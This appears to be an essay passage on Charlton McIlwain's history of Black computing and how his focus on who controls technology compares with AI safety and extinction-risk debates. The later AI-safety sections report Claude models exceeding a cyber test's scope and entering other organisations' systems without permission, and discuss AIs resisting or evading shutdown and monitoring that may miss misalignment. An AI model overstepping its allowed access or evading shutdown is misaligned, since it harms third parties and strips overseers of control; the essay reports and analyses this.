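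### What Black networks and businesses achieved

The first half of *Black Software* is about people who got involved without waiting to be invited. In a Data & Society talk on the book, McIlwain said that 5.2 million African Americans had a computer at home in 1995, compared with 40 million white Americans. He thinks the phrase "digital divide" did real damage because it made those 5.2 million people invisible.

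Some had been online for years through AfroNet. A list published by the University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center (1993) describes it as a network of bulletin boards run by Black operators across North America. A bulletin board was a computer, often in someone's home, that other people dialled into by telephone. AfroNet's boards passed messages to one another, so a person could call a local board and join a discussion on all of them. Ken Onwere came up with the idea for AfroNet, and four other people helped build it, including Idette Vaughan, who ran a board called The BlackNet. McIlwain found that members included firefighters, police officers and teachers, that few had been to college, and that most had taught themselves from the manual.

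AfroNet combined participation with a good deal of control, because its operators could decide who joined and what the network was for. But it made nobody rich and did not last long. When commercial online services began competing for Black customers in the 1990s, CompuServe tried to persuade AfroNet's members to rebuild their network on its service. McIlwain told Wood that the effort failed and that CompuServe's rival AOL won the competition with NetNoir, a Black-run service.

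William Murrell, whose memory of going online in 1978 changed the course of McIlwain's research, spent five years at IBM and learned its machines well enough to reverse-engineer them. BlackPast's *William Murrell (1955- )* records that he opened MetroServe, a computer store and service business, in 1984, and that by the early 1990s it was the largest Black-owned computer store in Boston. The phrase "Black software" comes from that store. In *Making Space For Black Software*, an extract from McIlwain's book, Murrell recalls Kamal Al-Mansour walking in with digital pictures of Black churches and businesses, a collection he had made because the software he saw had no place for people like him. "I called it Black Software," Murrell says, and McIlwain later gave the phrase its wider meaning.

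Murrell owned his business and, McIlwain says, made millions from it. But a shop sells what manufacturers choose to make, so owning one gave him little control over computing. He also ran Go Afro, which hosted online forums and celebrity chats for a Black magazine and closed in 1998.

### The Universal Black Pages

The Universal Black Pages was a directory of websites about Africa and the African diaspora, started by Black graduate students at Georgia Tech. In his launch notice, *WWW* (1994), Alou Macalou said it would bring some order to the chaos of the net and show Black users where their presence online was strong and where it needed investment. Coen (2020), in *Derrick Brown (1969- )*, credits Brown with building it. But Brown told McIlwain and Weber (2022), in *Oral History of Derrick Brown*, that Macalou was the main developer. Brown said he could read code but not write it. He wrote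 the business plan, raised the money and edited the site.

By Brown's estimates, the directory grew from about 300 sites in late 1994 to 4,000 by early 1998 and had up to 30,000 visitors in a month. Each site had a review written by a person. The pages for Black fraternities and sororities were the most popular by far. Microsoft bought the front-page advertisement to help recruit a more diverse staff.

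The company behind the site did much worse. Brown raised about $20,000, mostly from friends who had graduated from Georgia Tech. The university's business incubator rejected the company, and the incubator's director told Brown privately that he doubted the company would survive, because the partners didn't seem to agree on who did what. At the company's organisational meeting in 1996, the partners quarrelled so badly that a director resigned. Nobody ever drew a salary or settled who owned the stock. The partners separated in 1997. Brown kept the site going alone for another year, and it closed in 2002.

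McIlwain generally attributes the disappearance of Black internet businesses to a lack of money. He told Wood that the founders he interviewed all had the same story, that "the capital dried up". Some had trained at Harvard, MIT or Stanford but knew few investors. They said that investors turned them down for no clear reason, and that a year or two later they saw other people using their ideas.

Brown's account only partly supports this. He says tensions between the partners surfaced as the money ran low, so a richer company might have lasted longer. But he blames the failure on the technologists' lack of respect for everyone else's work, and he didn't want to run a start-up anyway. NetNoir is also an imperfect example, since AOL invested in it and, as McIlwain told Science Friday in *The Black Engineers Who Opened Up The Computer Revolution* (2019), its founders made a lot of money when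 it was sold. Plenty of white-owned internet companies also disappeared in those years, including Infoseek, the search engine Brown used to find sites for his directory. The founders' stories make discrimination by investors plausible, but showing how much it mattered would require a comparison with similar companies run by white people.

Brown focused on KnowledgeBase, an organisation that placed about 1,500 used computers in homes and community groups. Georgia Tech's rules barred him from giving away some of its old computers, so he used them to set up a technology centre in Rome, Georgia, and returned them when the town had finished with them. The residents got participation without ownership, which was probably more useful to them than stock in the Universal Black Pages would have been.

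At the book talk, a software engineer asked McIlwain whether people like her had to choose between making money and doing good. He replied that "both are suspect", because people who take either route eventually get stuck. He could think of perhaps one commercially successful, Black-owned site with mainly Black content, and he wasn't sure it was still Black-owned.

### The EmTech MIT proposals

At EmTech MIT, McIlwain made three proposals for putting technology on a better path. First, he asked everyone who designs, regulates or sells technology to engage with race by learning how discrimination has worked in the field they are about to automate. Second, he asked them to pose different questions, as Wilkins had. Johnson's crime commission, by contrast, had asked how computers could help the police. Third, he asked them not to treat people as the problem.

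McIlwain had illustrated the last of these with the Covid-19 pandemic. Contact tracing began as a tool against a virus. When it emerged that Black, Latino and Indigenous people were catching it at higher rates, the country, in his view, began to see them as the threat. He wondered how long it would be before the police used the new tools against people protesting the murder of George Floyd, but offered no case in which they had.

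All three proposals are addressed to people who already have control, and they work best when ignorance causes the harm. McIlwain told the conference that the designers of mortgage algorithms had not considered the history of housing discrimination. If so, teaching them that history might help, but overcharging would still be profitable. McIlwain acknowledged the problem of incentives in an online discussion with the technology-policy advocate Mutale Nkonde, *Building Anti-Racist Technology & Culture*, where he said it was hard to think about technology designed to undo racism while there were incentives to use technology to criminalise people of colour.

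McIlwain offered Parity, a start-up with a platform for reducing bias in algorithms, as a model. According to Sara Brown, it used data from communities the algorithms might harm and had set up an advisory service with experts from a network at New York University. Parity was a private company, though its purpose differed from that of a firm selling software to the police. In Brown's description, the communities supply data but have no vote on whether anyone uses the algorithm.

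### Raihan's objection

Jensine Raihan reviews *Black Software* in *We Need Community Control of Technology, Nothing Less*. She argues that McIlwain wants Black Americans to outrun white supremacy when they should overthrow it. She writes that technology serves whoever owns it, and that as long as elites own it privately, they will use it to keep Black people down, however many Black engineers and entrepreneurs succeed. She thinks the careers of Murrell and Brown were so unusual that they prove the opposite of what McIlwain intends.

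Her alternative comes from the Black Panther Party, which in 1972 added "people's community control of modern technology" to the demands in its ten-point programme. Huey Newton, who co-founded the party, argued that America had built its technology with what it took from enslaved and waged workers, so the people had a claim to it. Raihan says McIlwain ignores this view.

She is unfair to him on some points. In the Slate essay, McIlwain approvingly presents Randolph's argument that technology is a collective creation, which is close to Newton's argument. *Black Software* also does not treat getting rich as the answer. It gives great weight to Anita Brown, a former secretary in Washington who ran a large email list for Black internet users, and credits her with realising that the revolution had to be "networked—not monetized". In his essay on reparations, McIlwain says change requires a "revolutionary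 rebalancing of social, economic, and political power".

By 2023 McIlwain sounded even less hopeful about technology. He told Vallejo and his own readers that it has been "fundamentally a tool for oppression", and that his book's question about whether new tools could help Black people outrun white supremacy was largely rhetorical. But when the book came out in October 2019, he told Science Friday that he had ended with the question because he was "still unsure". Raihan was reviewing the book, and a reader in 2019 could reasonably have taken the question as open.

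Only the part of her objection about remedies holds up. McIlwain calls for a rebalancing of power without saying who should give up what. In 2023 he was still optimistic because of technologists of colour who worked at private companies or ran their own businesses and were trying to get people to invest in their dreams. If Raihan is right that owners decide what technology does, those people will change little unless they become owners on a large scale, and McIlwain gives no plan for how they could.

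But private ownership can't be the whole explanation, because a police department ran the Kansas City database and a state agency ran Michigan's fraud system. Neither gave the people it harmed any say. Community control, which the Panthers demanded, would address this more directly than a change of owner, although Raihan doesn't explain who would count as the community or how it would decide. If a Black-owned company had sold Kansas City the same database, the police could still have used it to flood residents' streets with patrols unless residents had the power to switch it off.

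## How his argument relates to AI safety and existential risk

Kansas City's police could have switched off their database whenever they liked, but much of AI safety is about systems that might not do what anyone wants, including the people in charge of them. McIlwain does not appear to have published anything on that problem, or on alignment or human extinction, and his 2023 conversation with Vallejo doesn't touch on them. In a statement that Data & Society published with its tenth-anniversary event in September 2024, he said the institute works for people, "particularly those who rarely get a say in what technologies exist". He may have addressed these subjects in his welcome talk at that event or on a panel in October 2025, both of which are on video, or by signing an open letter.

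Serena Oduro of Data & Society has written about why AI safety needs a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the people and institutions around a system as well as its code. The announcement for the 2025 panel, in the Social Science Research Council's *Understanding AI with Data & Society* (2025), says concentrated power and weak regulation have led to AI that puts corporate priorities first. McIlwain wrote neither piece, and his colleagues' views can't stand in for his own. Any comparison between his argument and work on AI safety has to start from what he says about mortgages, benefits and policing, and its conclusions about advanced AI are inferences he might reject.

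### What goes wrong, and for whom

In most of McIlwain's examples, a system harms people while doing roughly what its owner wants. The best-known story in AI safety is very different. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so that they can't turn it off, and may turn their bodies into paperclips too (retold in Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*).

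Arguments of this kind usually depend on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a highly intelligent system may not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal.

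But the paperclip machine is also a case of bad problem definition, since it faithfully pursues a goal that somebody chose. McIlwain's examples also show that alignment is ambiguous. It can mean pursuing the goals of a system's developers or those of society. If a bank wants to charge whatever people will pay, an AI perfectly aligned with the bank will overcharge Black borrowers more efficiently than the current one does. Aligning it with society would require someone to decide what society intends, and McIlwain's history is largely about who got to make such decisions.

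Some AI systems do act in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a British government cybersecurity test, its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. McIlwain's account doesn't explain this well, since nobody asked for the behaviour or stood to profit from it.

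McIlwain and researchers on existential risk also count victims differently. McIlwain starts with Black people whom technology has harmed, from the 1960s to today. The researchers start with everyone, often including people not yet born. One definition of risk that Kasirzadeh lists is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By that measure, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people counts as 800,000 deaths, a far greater harm than any lending case could involve. This helps explain why the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on AI ethics, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". But the multiplication leaves out who is harmed, which is central to a civil rights claim. A borrower whom a bank overcharges because she is Black has a legitimate complaint even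 if the total harm nationwide is small.

McIlwain draws his evidence from things that have already happened, such as interest rates, fraud findings and old commission reports. Nobody can study extinction that way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead builds a chain of claims, one of which is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. The report supports this claim with Anthropic's experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how the company trained its current models, and tests of those models. Such reasoning is much easier to get wrong than a comparison of mortgage rates, but McIlwain's kind of evidence becomes available only after the damage is done. Michigan, for example, had made tens of thousands of false fraud findings before a review established the error rate.

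The hardest difference to reconcile is over who should decide. McIlwain calls for wider representation of people of colour. For sudden catastrophes caused by superintelligence, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control like the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring, strict rules for development and coordinated emergency responses. A fairly small group of experts would presumably run it. Johnson's crime commission also had capable experts, and they defined the problem in a way that led to computers for the police. Someone worried about extinction could answer that speed matters more than representation when a dangerous model is about to go online. McIlwain's published work offers no way to settle that disagreement.

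### Common ground

Both sides want systems tested before wide use, partly by outsiders, and both struggle to get the access this requires. Coots and colleagues could audit a lender properly only because they had every variable in its model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had to rely on Anthropic's internal version of the report they were reviewing. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, but few people would trust a fair-lending audit that the bank could veto.

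Both sides support testing, but for different purposes. Measuring a model's hacking ability doesn't show whether it treats loan applicants equally, and a lending audit won't show whether a model hides its abilities. A law that simply required "independent testing" could fully satisfy one side and do nothing for the other.

McIlwain and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation best known for warning that AI could cause extinction, both worry about concentrated power. McIlwain told Vallejo that technology has been "a tool to help those in power maintain that power". Bourgon told the podcast Clearer Thinking that concentration of power is a separate concern from existential risk, and that anyone who could control a superintelligence would become enormously powerful. He was talking about a machine that nobody has yet built, whereas McIlwain thinks the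 people who control technology have always had too much power.

### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh tries to connect the two kinds of concern. Most writing on existential risk describes what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. In accumulative risk, a series of smaller disruptions gradually wears down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major problem. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had already argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

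To show how this might happen, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI systems also enable discriminatory profiling, which deepens existing inequalities. This part of the scenario is closest to McIlwain's subject. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Disinformation stops people from cooperating, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

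If this is a realistic path to catastrophe, reducing discrimination also reduces existential risk, and Hinton was wrong to treat the two as separate. But discrimination plays only a small part in the scenario. The blackout, the crash and the wars would follow almost as easily if every algorithm treated Black and white people alike. Profiling would presumably add to the general distrust, but Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate by how much, and leaves it to later work to determine how to tell when accumulated harms have become dangerous.

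The conclusion also has a problem, because civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that the world would be unable to recover, which is what would make a catastrophe existential.

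The practical proposal is more convincing than the scenario. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. A lending regulator in that network would collect much of the evidence McIlwain asks for. But if the regulator's work is justified by the danger of civilisational collapse, officials could ignore any discrimination that doesn't add to that danger. McIlwain avoids this problem by treating algorithmic discrimination as a civil rights issue.

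### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many scholars of AI ethics have made the same complaint, though McIlwain doesn't seem to have.

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms is a causal claim, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each step of it. Such talk is said to increase hype and investment in AI, but it may be simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the resulting rush made people worry more about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, someone would still have to show that the money drew effort away from addressing current harms. Companies also have their own reason to take those harms seriously, because the harms damage their brands.

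Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, treats this as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals. It leaves open whether such warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

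Surveys of public concern leave a large gap in the evidence about institutions, because a person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. Some critics are mainly concerned with institutions. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both connected with Data & Society, who argue that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. A survey of the public couldn't detect that effect.

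McIlwain's history suggests how institutions might become distracted. The crime commission's technologists concentrated on police operations partly because they expected their tools to produce quick results there, and AI companies could similarly prefer the dangers their own engineers know how to study. But the clearest recent decline in federal attention to lending discrimination came from the Trump administration's decision to give disparate-impact cases lower priority as a matter of civil rights policy. Talk of extinction may also have weakened civil rights enforcement, but the administration's decision is enough to explain that decline.

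### What if nobody can control the system?

A safety researcher could accept everything McIlwain says about ownership and still object that it hardly matters who owns a system nobody can control. The control that matters to McIlwain is authority over a system, while the safety researcher wants to know whether the system will comply. A community with the legal right to shut down an AI gains little if the AI can evade the shutdown. Bourgon raised a more general doubt in passing: "does it even make sense to say that you can control a superintelligence?"

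The evidence on current systems is only moderately reassuring. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

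Models that are safe only because their abilities are limited become less safe as they improve. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out just over two weeks later. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. On this evidence the objection is sound, because if Black shareholders had owned Anthropic in July, they would have been just as unsure what its models might do.

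The reply is that people still choose whether to build and release such systems. McIlwain and the institute's director, Janet Haven, signed a letter in the programme for the anniversary event that refers to "the power we have, together, to choose our collective future" (Data & Society, 2024). Human choices and mistakes also play a part when models misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, all of which involved a set-up error that had connected a supposedly offline test to the internet. In the British test, the evaluators had deliberately turned on internet access, which was their standard practice until they changed it.

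This reply doesn't solve the technical problem. People can choose well only if their tests work, and one company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors. But the METR reviews leave open a question that tests can't settle. If a risk is probably low but nobody can rule it out, someone has to decide whether that is good enough for everyone else. McIlwain's question about who decides applies even to a system whose behaviour its owners can't guarantee.

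### Who decides in the congressional proposals

McIlwain doesn't appear to have commented on the frontier AI proposals now before Congress, so applying his question to them is an inference from his work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

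| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

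The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models grow in capability and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

All three would move some control from companies to the government. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. For McIlwain's purposes, this shift is progress only if the officials answer to the people a system might harm. Government control doesn't guarantee that, since Johnson's crime commission and Michigan's unemployment agency were both public bodies.

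The proposals also address a different kind of harm from the one McIlwain writes about. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could cover an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, but not a mortgage algorithm that overcharges Black borrowers, because that algorithm is doing what its owner intended. Neither it nor MiDAS would be likely to count as advanced AI anyway. The most useful provision for McIlwain's side may be that all three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

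The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights answers the question of who decides more directly. Its 2026 recommendations call for affected communities to help select auditors and to sit on oversight boards with real authority. Hashim and colleagues mention no such role in the three proposals, though their short news article could easily have left one out. They report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers who do the hiring can favour auditors who look for some problems and not others. Letting communities help choose auditors would weaken that advantage, and board seats with real authority would give communities a way to refuse a system, which McIlwain's own proposals lack.

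It is less clear whether such boards would work for frontier AI. Members would need access to secret technical information and enough expertise to judge it, and someone would have to decide who counts as the community, a question Raihan also leaves open. If the risk is extinction, the affected community is everyone, and Congress already has some claim to represent it. The case for special representation is stronger when the people harmed are a minority that the majority can outvote. A benefits claimant in Detroit, for example, would probably gain more from a seat on the board that approves a fraud detector than on one that approves the next frontier model.
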